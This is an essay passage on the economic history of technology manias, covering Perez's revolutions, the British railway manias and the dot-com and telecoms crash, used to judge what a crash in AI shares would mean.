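The first two or three decades are the installation period. The old industries have little room left to grow, so investors move their money to the new ones. Many of the new firms fail, but a few succeed so well that there is soon more money than projects to spend it on. By then engineers have mastered the technology. A canal builder, for instance, could be confident of connecting any two rivers. Investors mistake this confidence for a guarantee that customers will pay, and start buying shares to resell rather than to collect dividends. The boom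 ends in a crash. Governments then rewrite the rules of finance, and control of investment passes from financiers to the companies that make things. In the deployment period that follows, businesses in the rest of the economy learn to use what was built during the boom.

| Start | Revolution | Bubble | Crash | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanised industry and canals | Canal mania | 1793 | "Great British Leap" |
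| 1829 | Steam and railways | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel and heavy engineering | Several, in railways, ports, telegraphs and other infrastructure | 1890–93 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US |
| 1908 | Cars, oil and petrochemicals | The 1920s boom | 1929 | Boom after the Second World War |
| 1971 | Computing and digital communications | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | Uncertain in 2009 |

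Critics' main worry is that five cases are too few. Roehner (2003) admired Perez's 2002 book setting out the scheme, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, but warned in a review of the same title that five cases can't support firm conclusions about a mechanism with more than five adjustable features. He also noted that most of the evidence was descriptive, and quoted Perez calling the results tentative.

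The table gives some grounds for this worry. Three of the revolutions have one bubble, another has several and the latest has two. The post-war boom began more than fifteen years after the crash of 1929. Perez has also moved the turning point of the computing revolution. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, her 2002 book placed it at the dot-com crash, but by 2019 she was comparing the present to the 1930s and still waiting for a golden age. In 2022 she wrote that the revolution seemed to be "stuck" around its turning point. Just Two Things' newsletter *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) quoted the remark but argued that the original model was still working. In *Articles and Blogs*, a list of her writings, Perez summarises a June 2022 post that gives six reasons why the installation period has lasted so long.

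Perez's defence of her scheme makes it less useful for forecasting. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, hold that nobody can judge frameworks of this kind correct or incorrect, because each divides up history to answer a different question. They also found the historical data scant and contested. If no evidence could count against the scheme, it may still help organise history, but it can't predict what will follow a crash in AI shares. Economists have similarly argued over whether growth moves in long waves, and Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reported no general consensus that such waves exist. Perez distinguishes her revolutions from regular waves in growth, but critics can question whether either pattern is real.

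Perez's scheme also includes no failed technologies, because she began with revolutions and looked for the crashes that accompanied them. A proper test would need hyped technologies that failed and important ones that spread without a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out in *Bubbles and Crashes* that such cases exist.

AI may not belong in the table. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) applied the scheme to AI, but Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, classifies AI as a late part of the computing revolution, much as plastics were part of the age of mass production. On that view, AI is a revolutionary technology but not a separate technological revolution, so it doesn't need to have its own crash and golden age. Perez adds that the golden age of computing depends on political reforms that may not happen.

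### Gains that go to users

Even a very useful technology can be a bad investment if competition passes its benefits to users. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10, and a new machine cuts the cost to $6. The first firm with the machine can charge $9.50, win all the customers and make an extra $3.50 on each sale. If it sells a million units a year and investors expect the extra profit to last forever, they will value that profit at $70 million, using a discount rate of 5%. But suppose that after two years rivals buy the same machine and force the price down to about $6. Two years of extra profit were worth only about $6.5 million at the start. Investors who paid $70 million have lost more than 90% of their money, while customers save about $4 on every purchase.

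Pástor and Veronesi think that workers and consumers normally gain more than producers from a new technology in the long run. In a version of their model where the extra profits end after some years and all later gains go to labour, share prices still rise and fall.

Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, reviews estimates of how much of the gain from research and development goes to the companies that do it. They typically earn 10–15% a year on it, while the return to society as a whole is well over 40%. Part of the difference goes to other businesses. Alexander Graham Bell made a decent return on the telephone, but others made far more by finding uses for it. The gap varies widely between industries. One set of estimates Morck cites puts it at 49 to 62 percentage points for computers, but at almost nothing for general machinery and equipment.

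Owners of expensive networks are especially vulnerable to price competition. Once a railway or a cable is in place, carrying a little more traffic costs very little, so rival owners may cut prices to a level that never repays the cost of construction. The builders can go bankrupt while the network keeps running under new owners. Competition therefore explains why many investors in a useful technology lose money, but some firms escape it, for example through patents or because customers want to be on the same network as everyone else.

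Shareholders can lose money because a technology fails or because competition passes its gains on to customers, so low profits alone don't show which has happened. Prices and use together help distinguish the two. When competition passes on the gains, prices fall and people use the technology more. Firms with a failing product may also cut prices, but they still lose customers. AI companies could go bankrupt in either case, but their bankruptcies would support sceptics who doubt that the technology is useful only if customers were leaving.

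### Delay

The gains from a technology can also arrive much later than investors expected. The best-known study of such a delay is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. Economists at the time were puzzled that decades of computing had done so little for productivity, and David argued that electricity had been similarly slow to raise it. Electric power became available around 1880, but American productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

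Much of the reason was the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new factory and engineers who knew how to design it, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked.

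Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column on the economics of technology, lists more mundane obstacles in present-day organisations, such as purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training and employees who prefer their old routines. It also gives the example of digital music. Engineers had worked out how to compress music files, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no workable licences or payment systems. A legal streaming business took about two decades to develop. The column concludes that such obstacles delay technologies but don't make them fail. But its examples are technologies that eventually overcame the obstacles, which could permanently stop a weaker technology.

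A delayed payoff can by itself make share prices crash. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 due in five years is worth $62 today, and $100 due in fifteen years is worth $24. If investors discover that a payoff is ten years further away than they thought, the shares should lose about 60% of their value, even if the payoff is as large as they expected. Companies that borrowed heavily may fail before it arrives.

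Electricity, though, is a poor example of a crash caused by delayed productivity gains. Its gains arrived during the 1920s, while share prices were soaring, and the crash did not come until 1929.

"The Productivity J-Curve", a 2021 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, turns the idea of delay into a more exact theory. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to redesign their processes, retrain staff and build know-how. Official statistics miss most of these investments. While firms are making them, statisticians count the labour but not the asset it creates, so productivity seems to stall or fall. Later, statisticians count the extra goods but not the hidden asset that helps to produce them, so productivity seems to grow faster than it does. On a graph, the dip and later climb form a J.

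Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years it assigns 10 of them to reorganise production around a new technology. In the third year all 100 make goods again, and the new methods raise output to 120 units.

| Year | Goods made | Recorded productivity | Productivity with the hidden asset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
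| 2 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

In years 1 and 2, the last column counts the 10 workers' reorganisation as output worth 10 units a year. By year 3, the firm has an asset worth 20 units. If using the asset costs 20% of its value each year, that adds 4 units to the firm's inputs, and productivity is 120 ÷ 104, or about 1.15. Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by a third, while true productivity stays level and then rises by only about 15%.

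Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to computer hardware and software in the United States and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was almost 16% higher than official figures showed. They estimated the hidden investment partly from companies' share prices, so overpriced shares would make that estimate too high.

If the reorganisation is useless, the 100 workers will make 100 units in year 3, as they did before, but the recorded figures for the first two years will be the same as if it had worked. A disappointing start can precede either success or failure, and promoters of a bad technology can also say that the gains will take time. We can use the theory to tell the two apart only if someone says in advance when the gains should appear. Electricity's gains took about forty years, and if AI's supporters may wait that long, no result in the next decade could count against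 their claims.

### Manias as a cure for underinvestment

Morck argues that manias may be good for an economy because society gains more from research than the companies that fund it. A company pays for research only if it expects its own return to cover the cost of capital, so many projects that would benefit society go unfunded, and companies invest far too little in innovation. Governments try to correct this with patents and subsidies, but Morck cites evidence that both often work badly. For example, patent holders can block later inventors, and officials are poor at choosing projects that will succeed.

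A mania makes up some of the shortfall by accident. Nobody can calculate the value of a radically new technology, because the calculation requires future prices, costs and probabilities that are unknown. So people copy investors who seem to be doing well. Early gains attract money, the money raises share prices, and the higher prices look like further success. Eventually people fund projects that a careful investor would refuse. The crash ruins many shareholders, but society keeps the technology. Morck calls this pattern a Kindleberger cycle, after Charles Kindleberger, who wrote a history of financial manias.

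He also suggests that economies prone to manias have outcompeted the others. France suppressed share speculation after a disastrous bubble in 1720, and by 1852 it had only 750 miles of telegraph wire, while telegraph lines and railways already spanned Britain. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

One objection is that people could have spent the money better. A high average return on research doesn't show that the last project funded in a mania was worth its cost. Investors in a mania also pay for construction, duplicated networks and fraud, which the estimates of social returns don't cover. Pástor and Veronesi note that billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused when they wrote.

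Morck admits that investors spend money indiscriminately during manias, but argues that this may still be better than investing too little with care. He cites a model by the economist Kevin Lansing in which the benefits of a technology bubble exceed its costs if the return to society is more than 2.5 times the private return. If companies earn 15%, for example, the return to society would have to exceed 37.5%. Typical estimates for research meet this condition, but those for general machinery would not. Morck concedes that direct comparisons of the gains and losses are "remarkably rare".

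The balance also depends on how much investors borrowed. If they lose their own savings, the damage may stay mostly within the stock market, but if they have borrowed heavily, banks can fail and stop lending to healthy businesses. Morck reports estimates that financial crises have cost between 2.4% and 20% of annual output, with most towards the lower end. He would therefore let manias happen but limit the credit that finances them.

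Most of the manias Morck lists left a useful technology behind, so his history has the same selection problem as Perez's. He does mention two with no obvious benefit for society, the Dutch tulip mania and the 1990s craze for Beanie Babies soft toys. His argument allows for failed technologies. Investors in a mania can't tell good technologies from bad ones, so they overpay for both, and society comes out ahead if the successes are valuable enough to make up for the failures. If he is right, a crash in AI shares would be almost no evidence for or against the technology. Someone could also think the AI boom was worth the risk and still expect the technology to disappoint.

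## The British railway manias

Britain had three railway manias in about thirty years, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, though people who cite railways in defence of AI usually mention only the second. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has written about all three. Shareholders eventually did well out of the lines promoted in the 1830s, but they lost heavily in the 1840s. In the 1860s they lost money again, partly on securities they had thought safe. All three manias left the public with a much bigger network.

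### The 1830s: a crash that paid in the end

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830 and was a success. In 1835 and 1836, with only a couple of such lines to judge by, investors committed more than 8% of a year's national output to building more. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) uses this mania as a counterexample to the belief that every boom in share prices ends badly for investors.

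People bought railway shares in instalments. The buyer of a £50 share might put down £2. This deposit paid for surveys and for getting the act of Parliament that a company needed to make landowners sell. Once construction began, the company issued a "call" for another £3 or £5 every few months until the holder had paid the full £50.

Share prices soon collapsed, and Britain went through financial panics and long depressions before the economy revived in 1843. The calls continued throughout, and construction typically cost about twice what the engineers had estimated. By January 1840 shareholders had put £18.0 million into a large group of the main lines, excluding the three best established, and their holdings were worth £14.9 million on the stock market. Some people paid others to take their shares so they could escape the remaining calls.

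Returns improved once the lines opened and passengers came. In June 1835, a shareholder in what became the London and South Western Railway had paid £10 on a share that would have sold for £5.50. By the end of 1843, a shareholder who had kept that share and taken up a fair portion of every later issue would have paid in £95.50, nearly double the £50 they had expected to pay, for a holding worth £172. In late 1844 the holding paid dividends at a yearly rate of 9.7% on the money invested, when government bonds paid about 3%. Most lines did less well. Across 52 established railways, dividends averaged 4.3% of the money paid in by early 1843, barely enough to justify the risk, and rose to 7.3% by 1847, still below the 10–15% that promoters had promised.

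The railway shares of the 1830s crashed, but they were not a bubble, because later earnings justified the investment. Odlyzko thinks this may be the only large mania of which that is true. This outcome also misled the next investors, who had seen sensible people wrongly predict ruin.

### The 1840s: more track than traffic

Two good harvests ended the depression, interest rates fell, and the lines from the 1830s were paying rising dividends. About 2,000 miles of railway were open at the end of 1843. Parliament authorised another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters all bought shares.

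Subscribers normally paid a 10% deposit and owed the rest, which made share prices extremely sensitive to expectations. Suppose buyers think a £50 share will be worth £55 when the line is finished. With £5 paid and £45 still owed, it should sell for about £10, twice the deposit. If the expected value drops to £45, a fall of less than a fifth, the share is worth nothing.

The best-known index of railway shares peaked at 167.9 in summer 1845 and had lost 64% of its value by the close of 1849, when it stood at 60.5, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). The index covers a few established lines, so the losses were not confined to reckless new companies. Charlotte Brontë's shares, issued at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20.

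Railway spending peaked two years after share prices did. It reached about £44 million in 1847, more than 7% of national output, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Shareholders had to pay calls, the remaining instalments on their shares, whatever the shares were worth. A half-built line earned nothing, so it usually seemed better to finish it. Many people blamed the calls for the fall in share prices and expected a recovery once construction stopped, but the new lines cost too much to build and earned too little.

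| | Forecast for new lines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile | About £20,000 | About £30,000–40,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | About £2,000 | Mostly £1,000–1,500 |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | About 40% | About 50% |
| Yearly profit on the cost of construction | 6% | About 1.8% |

The last row follows from the midpoints of the ranges in the other three. Investors had been hoping for 10%, but the three errors together removed more than two-thirds of the profit, though none was absurd on its own.

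The East Anglian Railway was an extreme case. Its promoters told Parliament that they would build 87 miles at £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a mile each year. They built 68 miles at £18,342 a mile. As late as 1855, the line took in only £687 a mile, and its ordinary shareholders had still not received a dividend.

Odlyzko's figures for the whole industry show the effect of the new lines on the average:

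| Year | Miles open | Yearly revenue per mile | Construction cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £35,700 |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £35,000 |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £3,300 | £31,800 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £31,700 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | £34,200 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £35,200 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £35,200 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £35,100 |

Between 1844 and 1850, railway mileage almost tripled, while total revenue rose by less than 90%. If the old lines kept earning what they had in 1844, the new ones brought in only about £1,470 per mile a year. People were using the railways more than ever, but not enough to pay for almost three times as much track.

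The public preferred to blame fraud, above all that of George Hudson, the "Railway King", who ran several of the largest companies and had been cheating his shareholders. Odlyzko accepts that fraud was common but doubts that it caused the losses. Profits also collapsed at honest, well-run companies, and construction costs stayed high even after the crash, when investors were watching closely and professional accountants were checking the books.

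### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko also claims that anyone could have foreseen the disaster by mid-1846 from newspaper figures and simple arithmetic. In 1845 the railways took in about £6 million (this study uses a lower revenue series than the table above). Investors were preparing to have £200–400 million invested in railways by about 1850, and expected a 10% annual return. That would have required profits of £20–40 million a year. Even if running costs took only a third of revenue, the public would have had to spend £30–60 million a year on rail transport, five to ten times as much as in 1845.

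Companies took their forecasts from "traffic takers", specialists who estimated how much traffic already used the roads and canals along a proposed route. They assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the stagecoaches had. This rule had worked very well in the 1830s, but in the 1840s hardly anyone added up the forecasts for all the lines. Coach owners paid tax according to how many passengers they could carry, and the statistician George Porter had used this to estimate that people travelled about 358 million miles by coach in 1834. Twice that distance, at two old pence a mile, would bring in about £6 million a year in fares. Freight in its usual proportion would add £3 million, making £9 million. The traffic takers' separate forecasts implied total revenue of at least £24 million, probably because rival lines were counting the same customers.

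Dionysius Lardner, a well-known populariser of science, did much of this sum in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1846. He pointed out that the 9,000 miles then authorised would need £27 million a year from the public to earn even a 5% return. The number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He then dropped the subject, citing lack of space, and investors kept investing. Odlyzko sees the same neglect of demand in the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

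The most influential critics had other concerns. *The Times* and *The Economist* feared that railways would starve other industries of capital, and James Morrison, a very rich merchant and member of Parliament, feared that they would make exorbitant profits as monopolies. Neither warning would have deterred investors who hoped to share in those profits.

Odlyzko makes a good case that the expected revenue was impossible in the time allowed. His evidence for what investors expected is weaker, since he has to infer the totals from the mileage they planned and the dividends they hoped for. The traffic takers' method, used correctly, would also have been badly wrong, forecasting revenue of £9 million for 1851 when the actual figure was £14.4 million. The method assumed that traffic would jump once when a line opened and then stay level, but traffic kept growing. Morrison understood this, and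 in 1846 he predicted that railway profits could reach £28 million a year in twenty or thirty years, which they did in 1875. Railways eventually earned the sort of money that the investors of 1845 had imagined, but most had expected it by about 1850.

Investors also had some reason to distrust the pessimists. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch had been saying since 1832 that railways would be good for the country and bad for shareholders. He was wrong about the lines of the 1830s, and although he was right about those of the 1840s, he had no calculation to show why they were different.

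Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, dispute the common picture of foolish amateurs, using the lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Women and clergymen, the proverbial victims, put up 1.2% of the capital, while merchants put up 30.7%. The top 4% of subscribers put up about half. At least 30.6% of the Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares. There is also no clear sign that insiders exploited other investors. Members of the committees that promoted new lines invested heavily in them, and their choices did no better than other people's at first and somewhat worse in the long run.

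These lists are incomplete, because the one for 1846 leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000 and subscribers could sell to people whose names never appeared. Among shareholders in the Great Western Railway, whose registers survive for three dates, women and other inexperienced investors were more likely to buy late and lose money. Still, the study is good evidence that experienced businesspeople provided most of the original money.

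This finding is compatible with Odlyzko's, since experienced people can make a mistake together, and he too thinks that educated and well-connected investors were wrong. The disagreement is over whether the mistake was reasonable. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, finds that share prices predicted changes in dividends over the short term but not over the longer term, and calls investors short-sighted but rational, given what they expected. Odlyzko considers the expectations themselves irrational, because the figures that contradicted them were public. Campbell's price evidence fits both views. Neither account gives much support to Pástor and Veronesi's theory that prices fell because railways were becoming a risk to the whole economy. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested that theory in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, using daily share prices, and found little evidence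 for it.

### The 1860s: hidden risk

Odlyzko (2024) writes in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* that after the 1840s, "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." Investors were avoiding only ordinary shares, which paid an average dividend of 1.83% in 1850 and just 3.06% in 1858, about the same as government bonds. They were happy to buy railway bonds and preference shares, which companies had to pay before ordinary shareholders received anything. These had been yielding nearly 5% with almost no defaults because Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow, and ordinary shareholders absorbed the losses.

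Towns without a railway still wanted one, and contractors wanted the work. With help from lawyers and financiers, they got around the limits by using new financial arrangements and accounts that outsiders could not follow. Official figures, which miss some of the borrowing, show that between 1860 and 1870 railways added £91 million of preference shares and only £39 million of ordinary shares. Bonds and preference shares thus became riskier, and most buyers didn't notice.

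In May 1866 the finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed, and the government suspended the gold standard to stop the panic. Railway shares, which had already fallen sharply, crashed again in 1867 when investors learned how much the big companies had been concealing. Industry leaders appealed for help, and this time the government refused.

The network grew from about 10,000 miles in 1860 to about 15,000 in 1870. That was roughly half of the track Britain added between 1860 and 1914, when the network was near its peak of about 20,000 miles. It was another disaster for shareholders. Like the investors of the 1840s, many had been wrong about how much money the trains would make, but they had also been wrong about what they owned.

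### What the railways were worth to Britain

By 1891 the average person in Britain took a train every other week. Economic historians estimate the value of railways by calculating "social savings", the extra amount it would have cost to move the same people and goods the same distances without them. Gary Hawke made the first such estimates for England and Wales. His figure for passengers in 1865 was either 1.6% or 5.8% of national output, depending on whether first-class passengers would otherwise have gone by stagecoach or hired a private carriage. Critics objected that the result depended too heavily on an assumption about comfort. One of them, Terry Gourvish, thought the evidence was consistent with anything from 0.6% to 14.2%.

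Hawke gave no value to the time that passengers saved. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, includes it, assuming that third-class passengers would otherwise have walked. In 1865 the train cost these passengers £4.6 million more than walking, but saved them time that Leunig values at £10.6 million, based on their wages. First-class passengers gained mainly from cheaper travel.

By this measure, the saving for all passengers was about 1.5% of national output in the early 1840s, 5% in 1865 and 14% in 1912. By 1912 trains were saving people 5 billion hours a year, about as much time as 1.8 million workers spent at work. Leunig estimates that passenger railways accounted for around a sixth of economy-wide productivity growth.

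Social savings overstate the benefit, because many people who took a train in 1912 would have stayed at home if they had had to walk. Allowing for this, Leunig puts the gain at about 3% of output in 1865 and 6% in 1912. But these figures exclude freight and wider effects, such as the competition that local monopolies faced once goods could travel. Much of the gain was free time, which official measures of national income exclude. In a survey of the method, Leunig argues that free time should count because travellers would have been willing to pay for it.

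American historians have had a similar argument. In the 1960s Robert Fogel claimed that railways were less essential to the United States than commonly assumed, since canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight of 1890 at a modest extra cost. In 2016 the economists Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck instead estimated how much railways had improved each county's access to markets. They found that without railways, American farmland would have been worth 60% less in 1890, a loss equivalent to about 3% of national output a year. Fogel's estimate of the agricultural loss was only slightly lower.

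Even by sceptical estimates, railways were one of the most valuable technologies of the century. But the gains were a few per cent of output for decades, and British passengers received most of their gains long after the crash. Someone who judged the railways in 1850 by what they had added to the economy so far would have greatly underrated them.

### Whether the mania was worth it

Useful railways don't by themselves justify the manias, because Britain might have built a better network without them. The economic historian Mark Casson designed a network that would have given Britain the same service in 1914 with 13,000 miles of route instead of 20,000. He estimated that it would have saved about 25% of construction costs, less than the reduction in mileage because it required better facilities in some places. Odlyzko (2016), in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*,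 calculates that this saving equals some 15% of a year's national output. The 25% figure is plausible. In the 1850s Robert Stephenson, the leading railway engineer of the time, made several estimates of the waste in the much smaller network of his day, ranging from 14% to about 25%.

Casson thinks Britain could have avoided most of this if the government had kept up the planning role that one of its departments briefly had in 1844 and 1845. Odlyzko accepts Casson's design for the network but doubts that the government of the time would have produced it. Casson designed it knowing what traffic was like in 1914, whereas officials in the 1840s would have had to rely on their own expectations. Nearly everyone then believed that railways would earn their money by connecting big cities in the straightest possible line, but most of the business came from short journeys. The prime minister, Robert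 Peel, strongly supported such direct lines. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw told a meeting of experts that government planners would have laid down "rigid unbending straight lines" and left many towns without a service, and apparently nobody there disagreed.

AI has revived the question. Bezos and others have suggested that a bubble can be good for society even if investors lose. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, a column first published in the *Financial Times* that November, put the idea to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who co-wrote a history of financial bubbles. They were less enthusiastic. Quinn said that building railways through a bubble, while much of Europe used central planning, left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems. Quinn is on Casson's side of the argument, and Odlyzko's doubts about planners apply to his claim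 too. Odlyzko told Harford that the 1830s mania was a success for investors who persevered, but that it was debatable whether the 1860s mania's benefits to society outweighed the losses.

Quinn took some comfort from the 1840s, when banks stayed out of the bubble and the damage was limited. Still, in the autumn of 1847 Britain seemed close to a general financial collapse, and many people at the time partly blamed railway spending.

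The manias are easier to defend if the alternative was waiting decades for the same lines than if it was a slower, more careful boom. We can't know which would have happened, but Casson's estimate suggests that the waste was large, though far less than the total investment.

### A bust in finance

By the time the mania of the 1840s began, the technology was no longer in doubt. In 1845 railway revenue exceeded 1% of national output, and the established companies were paying good dividends. Investors misjudged how much more track the public would pay for, and how soon. When share prices hit bottom in 1849, the trains kept running and hardly any British railway went bankrupt, so the bust gave no reason to think less of railways as a form of transport.

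A crash in AI shares could be of the same kind if companies have built more data centres than their customers will pay for in the next few years. But the precedent is much less useful when people are unsure what a technology will be able to do. Odlyzko rejects the comparison with AI, telling Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

Investors in the boom of the 1830s faced something closer to that kind of uncertainty, since they had very little experience to go on. Promoters offered them ordinary steam railways, which succeeded, but also trains driven by sails and rocket-powered locomotives that were supposed to travel at several hundred miles an hour. The success of steam railways did not make rocket locomotives any more likely to work.

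## The dot-com and telecoms crash

Two industries collapsed between 2000 and 2002: the dot-coms, which did business over the internet, and the telecoms companies that built the long-distance fibre-optic networks carrying its traffic. People who defend AI by pointing to the internet usually have only the better-remembered dot-com crash in mind, but the networks used up far more real money. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, puts real capital investment at $10–20 billion for American dot-coms and $150 billion for American telecoms. Dot-com investors misjudged how a company could profit from a new technology, while telecoms investors misjudged how fast people's use of it would grow.

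### Internet company shares

The Nasdaq index closed at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by 23 September 2002, a drop of 77%. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, put the loss in market value at $4.4 trillion. An index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Adjusted for inflation, the Nasdaq did not regain its peak until January 2018.

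The share price of the online toy shop eToys shows how optimistic buyers had to be. At $86 a share, the company was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the leading American toy chain. In 1999 eToys had revenue of $30 million, an amount Toys "R" Us could take in a single day. Toys "R" Us also made a profit of $376 million that year, while eToys was deliberately losing money to win customers.

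If eToys had matched that profit immediately, its price would have been about 20 times its earnings, which is high for a toy shop but not absurd. But it needed years to get there. To give an investor a return of 10% a year over ten years without a dividend, the company would have to end up worth about $20 billion, three and a half times what Toys "R" Us was worth during the boom.

Like many dot-coms, eToys tried to "get big fast". In theory, the first firm to reach a large size would have low costs and no serious rivals, so early losses were an investment. The strategy worked only while shareholders were willing to cover those losses. eToys shares had fallen to $6.25 by November 2000 and were at nine cents when the company closed in March 2001. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, had expected traditional retailers to disappear soon. Toys "R" Us did close its American shops, but not until 2018,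 and partly because of heavy debts.

Most dot-coms were much smaller than eToys, and they survived about as well as firms in other young industries. Goldfarb and colleagues followed 788 internet firms that had sent business plans to one venture capital fund, counting only firms that had built a website and had something to sell. In 2004, 48% were still offering their service, independently or under a new owner. On average, about 14% of the firms closed each year from 2000. The rate was 15% a year among American carmakers in the 1900s, and it reached 30% among tyre makers in 1921, the year of their worst shakeout. Internet firms with venture capital were no more likely to survive than those without it.

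Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that there were too few dot-coms. If everyone believed that the first big entrant would take the whole market, founders with modest plans would have stayed out, leaving less competition for the firms that did enter. The survival rate fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. It is also a poor guide to returns, since a firm could survive and still be worth a fraction of what investors had paid for it. But it shows that a historic fall in share prices can coincide with a fairly ordinary rate of business failure.

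### Networks built for imaginary traffic

A false statistic did much to cause the telecoms bust. In 1997 a software company's white paper quoted Michael O'Dell, chief scientist at WorldCom's internet subsidiary UUNET, as estimating that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which means growing more than twelvefold in a year. *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry et al.), a report published by the US Commerce Department in April 1998, repeated the claim, so other people could then cite the government for it. In *off-topic*, a 2010 message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced the government's figure back through the white paper to O'Dell.

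Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the general public online. But Odlyzko estimated in *Internet growth* that from 1997 it only roughly doubled each year, with growth somewhere between 70% and 150%. The range is wide because most carriers kept their figures secret.

Simple arithmetic rules out the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The US government funded the internet's main network until the end of 1994, so there were good records of its traffic, which was about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in six years. At that rate, half a billion users would each have had to account for about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most people had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour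 a day.

In the 2002 Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen reported that UUNET routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. WorldCom said the figure had referred to capacity and denied any intention to mislead. By the end of 2000, O'Dell himself was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

Network builders made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to everything their cables carried. At the end of 1997, the public internet used only a tenth of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Figures in Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, make it possible to work out what demand should have been four years later:

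| Use | Bandwidth, end of 1997 (total = 100) | Yearly growth | Bandwidth, end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private data networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand grew about fourfold. Over the same period, companies increased the mileage of long-distance fibre fivefold, and engineers found ways to send about a hundred times as much data down each strand by using many wavelengths of light. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold.

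Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, went bankrupt despite forecasting traffic growth correctly. Odlyzko learned from lawsuits after the crash that its business plan had assumed traffic would double each year. The company had also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but they got them, encouraged by the belief in much faster growth. New technology and regulation had made it easier to enter the industry and harder to predict its future. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, regard those changes as essential to explaining the boom and bust.

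Many engineers knew the traffic claim was false. In a second off-topic message, Odlyzko summarised what members of the mailing list had told him. Veterans at large networks had stopped believing UUNET by the late 1990s, but they didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and the story helped them get money for equipment. At AT&T, managers were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year. When Odlyzko, who worked in the company's research laboratory, persuaded them in 2000 that it only doubled, many seemed disappointed, although AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold and the lower figure meant that the company was gaining market share.

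### Dark fibre and its buyers

The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) estimated that 95% of fibre was unused, or "dark", and Dreazen reported that only 2.7% of American fibre was in use. These figures exaggerate the waste. As Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains, digging a trench costs much more than the glass that goes into it, so it makes sense to lay a cable with up to 432 strands and leave most of them dark until someone needs them. Companies also postpone much of the expense by adding lasers and electronics later.

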